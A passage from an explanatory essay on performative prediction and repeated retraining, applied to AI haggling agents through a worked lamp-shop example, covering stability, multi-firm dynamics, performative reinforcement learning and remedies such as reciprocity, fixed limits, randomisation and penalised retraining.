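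Brown and colleagues also study groups that learn at different speeds, such as forum regulars and everyone else. In their version of the bank simulation, three groups responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable decisions than the slowest. The gap was 2.09% when the bank waited for every group to catch up before retraining. Waiting reduced the number of retraining rounds needed when reactions were not too strong, but took longer overall.

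The firm can also retrain on its entire log, but this does not help the lamp shop if shoppers adapt at once. The agent refuses only when more than 75% of past £100 shoppers bluffed, so over time it concedes in three rounds out of four. Shoppers bluff in exactly those rounds, and the shop averages £15.63.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend on every model the firm has deployed. It replaces the single stable model with a stable sequence, in which no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. The lamp shop's four-state cycle is not stable in this sense. On average, half of the £100 shoppers bluff during the cycle, so on the same data an agent that always conceded would have earned £20 instead of £18.75. But if the firm switched to that agent, those shoppers would all bluff and profit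 would fall to £15.

### Who adapts faster

Which side sets the terms can depend on how fast each one adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that chooses how often to update its model while people adjust at their own pace. A firm that updates much more slowly than people adapt can choose its model knowing how they will respond. If it updates much faster, people can choose their behaviour knowing how the model will respond, as ride-hailing drivers have done by logging off together, waiting for the software to raise fares, and logging back on.

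In the lamp shop, a firm that sets the terms commits to conceding 10% of the time and earns £18.25. If instead the agent retrains almost instantly and the shoppers act as a group, the shoppers would do best to keep their bluffing just below 75%, so that the agent always concedes. The shop would then earn just over £17.50, about 75p less. Shoppers would gain about £9 per customer on average, partly because every £80 shopper would now get a lamp.

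Zrnic and colleagues find cases where even the firm prefers to let people lead, including a standard classification model in which people can change their recorded features but not the outcome. The lamp shop isn't such a case, though it gives up little by letting people lead.

The shoppers' version works only if bluffing stays at 75%, and a crowd of strangers is unlikely to hold it there. At that point each additional bluffer would still save £18 after counting guilt and effort, so more would join in and retraining would make the agent concede less. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the population as a single player. A widely used AI assistant could come close to acting as one.

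Retraining slowly doesn't help a firm by itself. A shop that retrains every quarter on the last quarter's log, with shoppers who adapt within days, gets close to the £16.25 average. To gain from retraining slowly, it would have to choose each policy by considering how shoppers will react.

### Several learning firms

Shoppers carry tactics from one bot to the next, so one shop's generosity can change the requests another receives. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several learners that all predict the same outcome, which moves against their predictions. After every round, each learner partially adjusts, by a step whose size depends on the learning rate η. If the steps are small enough, the learners converge to a point that is both stable and optimal in this model.

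If the firms' collective influence on the outcome, *L*, is large enough, the process becomes chaotic. Two almost identical starting points can then lead to very different paths, so nobody can forecast the models far ahead. Adding firms raises *L*, so steps small enough for three firms may be too large for thirty. The process can also become chaotic with a single learner that has enough influence.

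In their simulation, the stable value is 0.7, and a learner starts at 0.2 with *L* = 14 and η = 0.05. Their formula then gives successive values of 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, with no sign of settling. The same formula implies that the learner can settle at 0.7 only if η(1 + *L*) is below about 0.48, and here it is 0.75. Cutting η to 0.03 would be enough for it to settle.

An influence of 14 is extreme, because the outcome moves fourteen times as far as the prediction. Piliouras and Yu also prove their results for a simple linear model. Their work is better evidence that large updates are risky than that shops with haggling bots will become chaotic. But it does suggest that a firm can't judge whether its own retraining will be stable without knowing how many other firms are retraining on the same customers.

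### Agents that bargain over several turns

The theory so far treats a model as making one prediction per person, but a bargaining agent makes a sequence of offers. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to this case, where deploying a policy can change both the rewards and how the other side responds to each move.

They show with a small example that a stable policy can again be worse than the optimum. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions *a* and *b*, and θ is the probability that it chooses *a*. Action *a* pays ½ − εθ and action *b* pays ½ + εθ, so using *a* makes *b* more valuable. An agent that always plays *b* earns ½ per step, and retraining gives it no reason to change because both actions then pay the same. The best policy plays *a* a quarter of the time and earns ½ + ε/8 per step. A bargaining agent could be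 in a similar position if occasional concessions kept customers coming to the shop, because retraining on immediate rewards would remove the concessions.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the training objective includes a large enough penalty λ, which discourages the agent from concentrating on a few actions. The requirement is

λ > 12*S*^(3/2)(2ε*r* + 5*S*ε*p*) / (1 − γ)⁴,

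where *S* is the number of situations the agent can be in, ε*r* and ε*p* measure how strongly the rewards and the responses react to the policy, and γ is now the discount on later rewards. With 100 situations, γ at 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.001, λ must exceed 60 million. If each step pays at most 1, the total reward can't be more than 10, so such a penalty would swamp it and the agent would barely optimise at all. A haggling conversation can be in far more than 100 situations. The theorem therefore shows that convergence is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a usable setting for a dialogue agent.

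The researchers also note that a firm observes the new environment only through data collected by its deployed policy, so each round of retraining is an offline reinforcement learning problem. Their guarantee for limited data requires the log to cover the actions that the next policy will take. If the agent has never refused a request, its log doesn't meet this condition for a policy that would.

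Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment drift toward its new state after each deployment and finds conditions comparable to those of Mandal and colleagues. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies retraining on partly corrupted data. That would cover a broken log or a fake conversation, but it covers an ordinary bluff less clearly, because the log accurately records a shopper's false claim.

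Most of this research looks for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for this and proposes one that converges to the optimum, which is best for the firm but not necessarily for its counterparts. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, compare employers who anticipate how workers will respond to a hiring rule with employers who only react. Anticipation raises the employer's reward and the share of skilled workers in a simple labour-market model, but lowers workers' overall welfare in a more elaborate one.

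### How an agent can get harder and stay hard

The lamp shop's agent could also become steadily harder instead of swinging back. Suppose, for example, that shoppers come to feel less guilty about deceiving software, so a bluff costs them £1 instead of £2. Bluffing is then worthwhile whenever the agent concedes more than 5% of the time. At the new resting point, the agent concedes half as often, but 75% of the £100 shoppers still bluff, because at that share the shop earns the same whether or not its agent concedes. A firm that tracked only the amount of bluffing would see no reason for the change. The shop still earns £17.50, while an £80 shopper's chance of getting a lamp falls from 10% to 5%.

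Making the agent tougher could itself reduce people's guilt about bluffing, because they might feel more entitled to lie. If each tougher version halved that guilt, the resting concession rate would fall from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and eventually close to zero. This is an inference, and the suppliers who matched a competitive chatbot's style were not shown to lie more.

Customers who leave can have a similar effect. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of user groups changes according to how accurately the model serves each group. A refusing agent serves £80 shoppers badly, and some may stop coming. If they fall from half the customers to a fifth, the share of bluffers at which refusing everyone pays drops from 75% to below 19%. Each departure makes refusal more profitable, which leads to more departures.

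In the extreme case, nobody asks for a discount because everyone knows the agent will refuse. The log then contains no requests, so retraining has nothing to learn from. The policy is performatively stable, like always playing *b* in Mandal and colleagues' example, but only because there are no data against it. If the £80 shoppers came back, the shop could earn more by occasionally conceding, but it would never find out. For a shop whose regular customers talk to each other, the cycle seems more likely to end this way than to keep swinging.

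### What a dialogue agent breaks

The convergence theorems measure the difference between two models by the distance between their parameters. That makes sense for a credit score with ten parameters, but not for a language model with billions. Two sets of parameters can be far apart and produce the same replies, while a small change could make the agent give in to a particular phrase. Shoppers respond only to the replies. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes versions that fit bargaining better, in which people react only to a model's behaviour or estimate it from a few examples.

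The loss of a large neural network is also not convex in its weights, so retraining may produce different policies from the same log depending on how it starts. The lamp shop's penalty on *c* worked because the policy was a single number. A model that only chose among a few bargaining moves, as *DiPS* chooses among personas, would be closer to the lamp shop's case.

The theory also assumes that the firm can measure its loss on the new data. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that sees how applicants' recorded features have changed but may wait years to learn whether they default. The bank eventually finds out, but a shop never learns the most that a shopper who accepted £75 would have paid.

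The distribution map may not be stable either. In the basic theory, deploying the same policy twice produces the same data. But a shop that reintroduced last year's agent would meet shoppers who had since read about it, some of whom now had AI assistants. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that people's reaction follows a fixed rule, let alone to measure its sensitivity. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how data change across many deployed models, and researchers mostly use simulated reactions. The numerical conditions are therefore little use for predicting whether a particular bargaining agent will settle. The distinction between stable and optimal policies still holds without them, as does the warning that strong reactions and large updates make swings more likely.

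A firm might at least test whether its agent is causing the changes in its log. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes ignoring the model for some cases and assigning them answers in a fixed pattern that is reversed at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they get a favourable answer, the answers are probably causing the change. In simulations with 100,000 cases, longer intervals made real effects easier to detect. The test also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no such effect.

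A shop could apply this to phrases, for example by giving discounts to people who mention a rival quote in one fortnight and refusing them in the next. It would need enough negotiations to detect a change in the number of such claims. Shoppers who noticed the pattern could wait for the generous fortnight, and their timing would look like an effect of the agent's answers.

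## Ways to interrupt the cycle

A firm can interrupt the cycle by changing how the agent treats people during a conversation, what goes into the log, how it trains the agent on the log, or what customers know about the policy. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people.

| Remedy | Step it changes | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness that depends on the customer's conduct | Deployment | One agent negotiated with 78 students |
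| Limits fixed outside the model | Deployment | Shops use them, but no known study measures their effect on bluffing |
| A promise to ignore customers' signals | Deployment and people's reaction | None, only proofs and simulations |
| Random variation in offers | Deployment, to improve the log | Firms run live comparisons, but not, as far as is known, to steady retraining |
| Removing manipulated chats | Retraining | None found |
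| Retraining that allows for people's reaction | Retraining | None, only proofs and simulated reactions |
| Secrecy or misstatement | People's reaction | One pricing experiment bears on secrecy, and only simulations on misstatement |

### Firmness that depends on the customer

When retraining makes an agent tougher in response to bluffs, honest customers get worse deals too. An agent could instead start out cooperative and become firm only with people who push. This is tit-for-tat, in which the agent answers each move with a similar one, and it needs no retraining.

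Jonker and Aydoğan (2021) describe Deniz, an agent they designed to advise people on what to offer. It opens with the best terms for its own side and concedes on a schedule that depends on how many rounds it expects. It also compares each of the opponent's offers with the previous one, and classifies a move as selfish if it improves the offer for the opponent but not for Deniz. If a selfish move follows a cooperative one, Deniz repeats its last offer. If a selfish move is the third uncooperative move in a row, Deniz makes a selfish move too.

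Seventy-eight students in Turkey and the Netherlands negotiated a job contract with Deniz. On a scale from 0 to 1, students without software support averaged 0.50 and Deniz averaged 0.69. The experiment had no version without tit-for-tat, so it doesn't show how much reciprocity contributed.

Jonker and Aydoğan also tried to beat Deniz themselves. When they made reasonable offers and waited, they scored 0.58 to its 0.68. When they moved their offers up and down, sometimes proposing terms worse than necessary for both sides, they scored 0.72 to its 0.53. They still call Deniz robust, noting that they had a chart of every possible deal to help them. A customer's AI agent might be able to make one too. Deniz reached no deal with a hard-headed opponent.

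Business students rated their willingness to face Deniz again at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the other students. They had also repeated their own offers more often, and Deniz had responded by doing the same. The ill will therefore came mostly from people who bargained firmly, though some of them may only have been holding to what they wanted.

Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built reciprocity into a language-model agent that divides camping supplies with a partner. Before each offer, the agent checks whether the partner's latest proposal was greedier or more generous than the one before. It then sets a number λ between 0 and 1, and a solver looks for divisions that maximise

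*S*own + (1 − λ) × *S*partner,

with a ceiling on the agent's own score. On average, λ was about 0.9 with greedy partners and 0.3 with generous ones, so the agent gave a greedy partner's points a tenth of the weight of its own. It picks one of the best divisions according to its tactics and the partner's likely response. If the partner makes no concession for three turns, it walks away.

In 100 simulated negotiations with an ordinary language-model partner, the offer-selection method raised the agent's average score from 20.1 to 21.2 points and lowered its partner's from 16.4 to 13.0, counting walkouts. Walkouts rose from 4% to 16%. They reached 85% with partners instructed to be greedy and 35% with partners instructed to be fair, who often refused to move from what they considered a fair deal. No human negotiated with the agent, but six experts rated individual offers on a four-point scale,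 giving the agent's offers 2.91 and the partner's 1.98.

Those 35% are a warning for the lamp shop. A shopper who can pay at most £80 and offers £75, then £80, has nothing left to concede, and an agent like this would soon leave her without a lamp. A bluffing shopper who can pay £100 can make the same offers, so although reciprocity protects a firm from people who keep raising their demands, it doesn't protect it from people who convincingly pretend to be poor.

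Making discounts more tedious to get doesn't help either. The £75 price is worth £5 to an honest £80 shopper and a net £18 to a £100 shopper who bluffs. If haggling were so tedious that each of them would pay £8 to avoid it, the honest shoppers would give up and the bluffers would carry on.

### Limits fixed outside the model

A maximum discount like Industry West's caps the cost of any one conversation, and retraining can't change it. Customers can still bluff their way to the maximum, so a firm may also want to fix how often it gives discounts. In the lamp shop, a program could decide at random, before the shopper writes anything, whether the agent may offer £75. The language model would conduct the conversation but couldn't influence the decision. If the program allowed the discount just under 10% of the time, bluffing would stop being worthwhile and the shop would earn about £18.25 per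 customer, as calculated earlier.

The decision on a discount has to apply to the shopper rather than to each chat. If she can keep starting new chats, each with a 10% chance of a discount, she has a 52% chance of getting one within seven tries. A shop that can't recognise returning visitors would find this hard to prevent.

Most of the harm falls on honest shoppers, as about 45 of every 50 who value the lamp at £80 leave without one. The shop also has to keep ignoring a log in which conceding to everyone looks better. No one appears to have published an experiment on whether a fixed rate deters people from bluffing.

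### Promising to ignore what customers reveal

A firm can also commit not to use some of what it knows. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) analyses a seller whose buyers place either a high or a low value on a product. Each buyer gives off a signal before she sees a price, for example by choosing an expensive or a cheap water bottle. A high-value buyer can disguise herself by choosing the cheap one. This lowers her payoff by *c*, because she wanted the better bottle, and it lowers the seller's payoff too.

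If the seller uses signals only some of the time, a disguise is less likely to pay off. The seller earns the most by using them with probability

*c* / (high value − low value)

and publicly committing to ignore them otherwise. All buyers then signal truthfully.

In the lamp shop example, where shoppers value the lamp at £100 or £80 and a disguise costs a shopper £2, this probability is 10%. Suppose the shop charges each shopper her full value when it uses signals and charges everyone £80 when it doesn't. If it never uses signals, it earns £20 per customer. If it always uses them, every £100 shopper disguises herself, and the shop earns £20 per customer minus whatever the disguises cost it. If it uses them 10% of the time, it earns £21 per customer.

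The shop keeps that gain. The £80 shoppers pay their full value in all three cases. The £100 shoppers come out £18 ahead on average. That is the same as if they disguised themselves from a shop that always looked, and £2 less than they would gain from a shop that never looked.

Low-value buyers can fare worse when high-value buyers bring in more money. In the researchers' simulation, half the buyers value the product at 15 and half at 5, and a disguise costs 5. The seller therefore ignores signals half the time and charges everyone 15 in those rounds, so low-value buyers can afford the product only in the other half.

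The model also covers a seller who can't make a binding promise. New buyers arrive in each round and estimate from past prices how often the seller uses signals. A seller that only minimises ordinary regret takes the buyers' past signals as given. Charging richer-looking buyers more was the better choice whatever those signals were, so the seller may do this in every round, and buyers notice and disguise themselves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that any such seller earns less in the long run than one that keeps the promise. A seller can earn as much as one that keeps the promise if it compares its results with those it would have had under a different policy, taking into account what buyers *would have done* in response. Ordinary retraining is closer to minimising ordinary regret, because it treats the log as fixed.

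These results come from proofs and simulations, and they assume that buyers can find out how often the seller treats people differently, either by pooling their prices or through an outside auditor. Buyers who negotiate with an agent in private chats have neither pooled prices nor an outside auditor.

Some laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, also let customers have a company erase their personal data, with exceptions. If some customers use this right more than others, the log becomes biased. Suppose that 45 of every 100 shoppers who are refused a discount at the lamp shop pay the full price, so refusing earns £15.75 per request, compared with £15 for giving the discount. If erasures leave the shop with records of 73% of the purchases and 87% of the walkouts, a gap like the one in Porat's experiment, refusing will appear to earn only £14.25, and the retrained agent will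 go back to giving discounts.

A customer who deletes the record of her purchase has the same effect on the agent as one who strategically refuses to buy, but she still gets the lamp. The shop could correct for this by keeping anonymous counts of sales and walkouts.

### Random variation in offers

An agent that usually concedes can refuse a small share of requests at random, which makes off-policy evaluation possible as long as the shop records the probability of refusal. Suppose 40% of the £100 shoppers are bluffing. The shop earns £15 per request by conceding and £10 by refusing, so refusing 5% of requests costs it an average of 25p per request. The honest shoppers it refuses also go without a lamp.

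In the earlier example, though, a sample of only 100 refusals could easily mislead the agent into hardening too early. To be reasonably confident, the shop would need around 330 refusals, which would take 6,600 requests at a 5% refusal rate. Its customers may have changed their behaviour by then.

Firms such as Pactum and Fliggy already run live comparisons. But a random refusal only shows how people respond to one refusal from an agent that usually gives in. To learn how people would adapt to an agent that usually refuses, a firm would have to use that policy with a separate group for months, and the two groups could not regularly share their experiences.

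Announced randomness can also encourage honesty. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a seller that sets personal prices from recorded features, which buyers can fake with some effort or expense. Its example is Home Depot, where researchers had found that Android users saw different prices and that a browser plug-in could hide which device a shopper was using. In the first phase, the seller announces that prices are random. Nothing a buyer reports can change her price, so she has no reason to misreport, and the seller learns how genuine features relate to what people will pay.

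A haggling shop could do something similar with two weeks of random, non-negotiable prices. The lamp shop would find everyone buys at £75 and half buy at £95. Once haggling resumed, it could estimate the number of bluffers from the fall in full-price sales. This works only if shoppers buy whenever the price is acceptable to them. Liu, Yang and colleagues assume buyers consider only the current purchase, but Porat's participants held out when they knew their answers would affect later prices.

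### Removing manipulated chats

Some manipulation is easy to see in a transcript, such as a stranger posing as the manager. If the agent is trained by imitation, removing these chats keeps it from copying the concession. If it is trained on profit, the firm should probably keep them and record the loss, because the loss discourages the agent from conceding again. Cursor similarly had to start counting broken tool calls as failures.

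Ordinary bluffs are much harder to find. One shows up in the log only when the agent refuses and the shopper then pays £95. If the lamp shop deleted these proven bluffs, every remaining refusal would end with the shopper walking out. Refusing would appear to earn nothing, so the next agent would concede to everybody.

The same problem affects any filter that treats the two groups differently. If it keeps a share *h* of the honest shoppers' chats and a share *b* of the bluffers', an agent trained on profit from refused requests will harden when the share of £100 shoppers who bluff passes

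0.75 × *h* / *b*.

If a very good filter removes 80% of bluffs and only 10% of honest requests, the threshold is about 3.4, so the agent will never harden, even if every £100 shopper bluffs and profit falls to £15. The agent learns from the filtered data to treat almost everyone as honest, although the bluffers still come to the shop.

A bad filter can do the opposite. Suppose it treats long, emotional pleas as manipulation and removes 40% of the honest shoppers' chats but only 20% of the bluffers'. The threshold falls to 0.56, and the agent may start refusing everyone even though conceding is still more profitable. The filter harms poor buyers both by treating them as liars and by removing their walkouts from the training data, which makes refusing look more profitable than it is.

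A firm could instead use the detector during conversations and refuse only the people it flags. If the detector were as accurate as the good filter and half of the £100 shoppers were bluffing, the lamp shop would earn £23.25 per customer instead of £20. Five of every 50 honest shoppers would leave without a lamp because they sounded like bluffers. That number might grow, since bluffers who fail can try a different story and the detector will have to become stricter.

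The accuracy figures here are invented. No one appears to have published a test of such a detector on haggling.

### Retraining that allows for the reaction

A firm can also leave the log alone and change the training objective. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, add a penalty to each round of retraining, so that the new model is

θₜ = the θ that minimises (average loss on the latest data) + λ*R*(θ, θₜ₋₁).

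The effect depends on *R*. If *R* measures the distance from the previous model, the updates get smaller. This helps when each log is limited in size, because plain retraining then keeps jittering around the stable model indefinitely. Kabra and Patel prove that the jitter dies away if λ grows every round. But if a firm kept increasing λ, its agent would eventually hardly respond to new data, including real changes in its customers. The model also still settles at the stable point, which may be far from the optimum.

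If *R* penalises large values of θ instead, it changes where retraining settles. In Kabra and Patel's example, a model predicts a number, and higher predictions raise both the average outcome and its spread. Suppose the average is 1 + 0.5θ and the standard deviation is 0.5 + 0.5θ. Plain retraining settles at θ = 2, but the optimum is θ = 0.5, where the loss is half as large. With *R* = θ²/2 and λ = 1.5, retraining settles at the optimum. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that a firm can't calculate the right λ without a good estimate of how people react.

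The two penalties also lead to different results in the lamp shop. In the version where the cost of bluffing varies among the £100 shoppers, the share who bluff is five times the concession rate *c*. If the firm subtracts 50 times the squared *change* in *c* from profit, successive rounds of retraining raise *c* from 0% to 7.5%, 11.3% and 13.1%, and it settles at 15%. By then 75% of the £100 shoppers bluff and the shop earns £17.50, no more than it would by never conceding. If the firm subtracts 50*c*² instead, as in the earlier example, *c* settles at 5% and the shop earns £17.75. The £80 shoppers would prefer the penalty on change, since it gives them a discount three times as often.

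Performative gradient descent aims for the optimum directly. Ordinary training asks how the loss would change on the existing data if the model changed slightly. This method also counts the change in the data. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, give one form of the gradient as the average, over data the current model produces, of

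∂ℓ/∂θ + ℓ × ∂log *p*θ(*z*)/∂θ,

where *p*θ(*z*) is the probability density of observing *z* when people face model θ. The first term is the ordinary gradient and the second is people's reaction.

In the lamp shop at a 5% concession rate, raising the rate by one percentage point directly adds about 5p per customer, but the extra bluffing takes away 2.5p, so the firm should raise the rate. The best rate is 7.5%, where the two effects cancel. Ordinary retraining accounts only for the first effect, so it keeps raising the rate past 7.5%.

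Using the method requires knowing how quickly bluffing rises with concessions. In tests on a standard loan dataset, it was more accurate than plain retraining, but the researchers simulated the borrowers' reactions, so they already knew the rule behind them. A shop would have to estimate how its own customers react, perhaps by varying the concession rate at random.

After its random phase, the pricing policy of Liu and colleagues estimates how far each buyer will have shifted her features and reverses the shift. For example, suppose a buyer saves £2 for each point by which she understates a score, and understating it by *x* points takes effort worth *x*²/4 pounds to her. Her saving minus her effort is largest at 4 points, so the seller adds 4 points back. A seller that ignores manipulation loses revenue in proportion to the number of buyers. With this policy, the loss grows only with the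 square root of that number, so 100 times as many buyers cause ten times the loss.

That correction works because everyone lowers their score by a similar amount, so richer buyers still look richer. With a claim like "I can't go above £75", a buyer either makes it or doesn't. Once every £100 shopper writes the same sentence as the £80 shoppers, the seller can't use it to tell the two groups apart, so adding an amount back no longer works.

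### Secrecy and misstatement

The lottery-ticket experiment by Bó and colleagues suggests that keeping a policy secret makes it harder for people to adapt to it. A bargaining agent's policy is harder to keep secret, because customers can test it in every conversation and publish the results.

Secrecy has other drawbacks. A promise to grant fewer than 10% of requests deters bluffing only if shoppers know about it. Secrecy also favours people who read discount forums over honest shoppers who don't know they can ask.

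A firm could go further and misdescribe its policy. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study this by separating the model people see, θ*D*, from the model the firm uses, θ*M*. The firm's loss is then

the average of ℓ(*z*; θ*M*) over data points *z* from D(θ*D*).

Since the firm could always choose the same model for both, separating them can't increase its lowest achievable loss and usually reduces it. One example is an airline that shows one fare on comparison sites and charges another on its own. Suppose 100 people would buy at £100, and each £1 increase in the advertised fare loses one buyer while each £1 cut adds one. An honest airline earns the most, £10,000, at £100. An airline that advertises £80 but charges £120 earns £14,400 from 120 buyers if nobody backs out.

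The lamp shop could instead understate how often it grants discounts. If it announced that it grants under 10% of requests but secretly granted all of them, at first nobody would bluff, every £80 shopper would get a lamp, and the shop would earn £25 per customer. But each discount would contradict the announcement, and once word spread, the £100 shoppers would start to bluff. The airline's trick is also fragile, because customers see the real fare before they pay. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues leave for future work the case where users learn how a system behaves by querying it repeatedly.

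Even so, they argue that the fear of losing customers won't stop firms from deceiving users. They add a "deception cost" that grows with the distance between the two models. In simulations with a synthetic market of 100 products and the loan dataset, small penalties let the firm keep most of its gain while users still faced a large mismatch. Penalties large enough to protect users reduced the firm's performance, so it had little reason to adopt them. Users could not push for stricter penalties because they never saw θ*M*, and people who need a loan or insurance often can't go elsewhere. They conclude that regulators should hold firms accountable for any difference between the model they disclose and the one they use.
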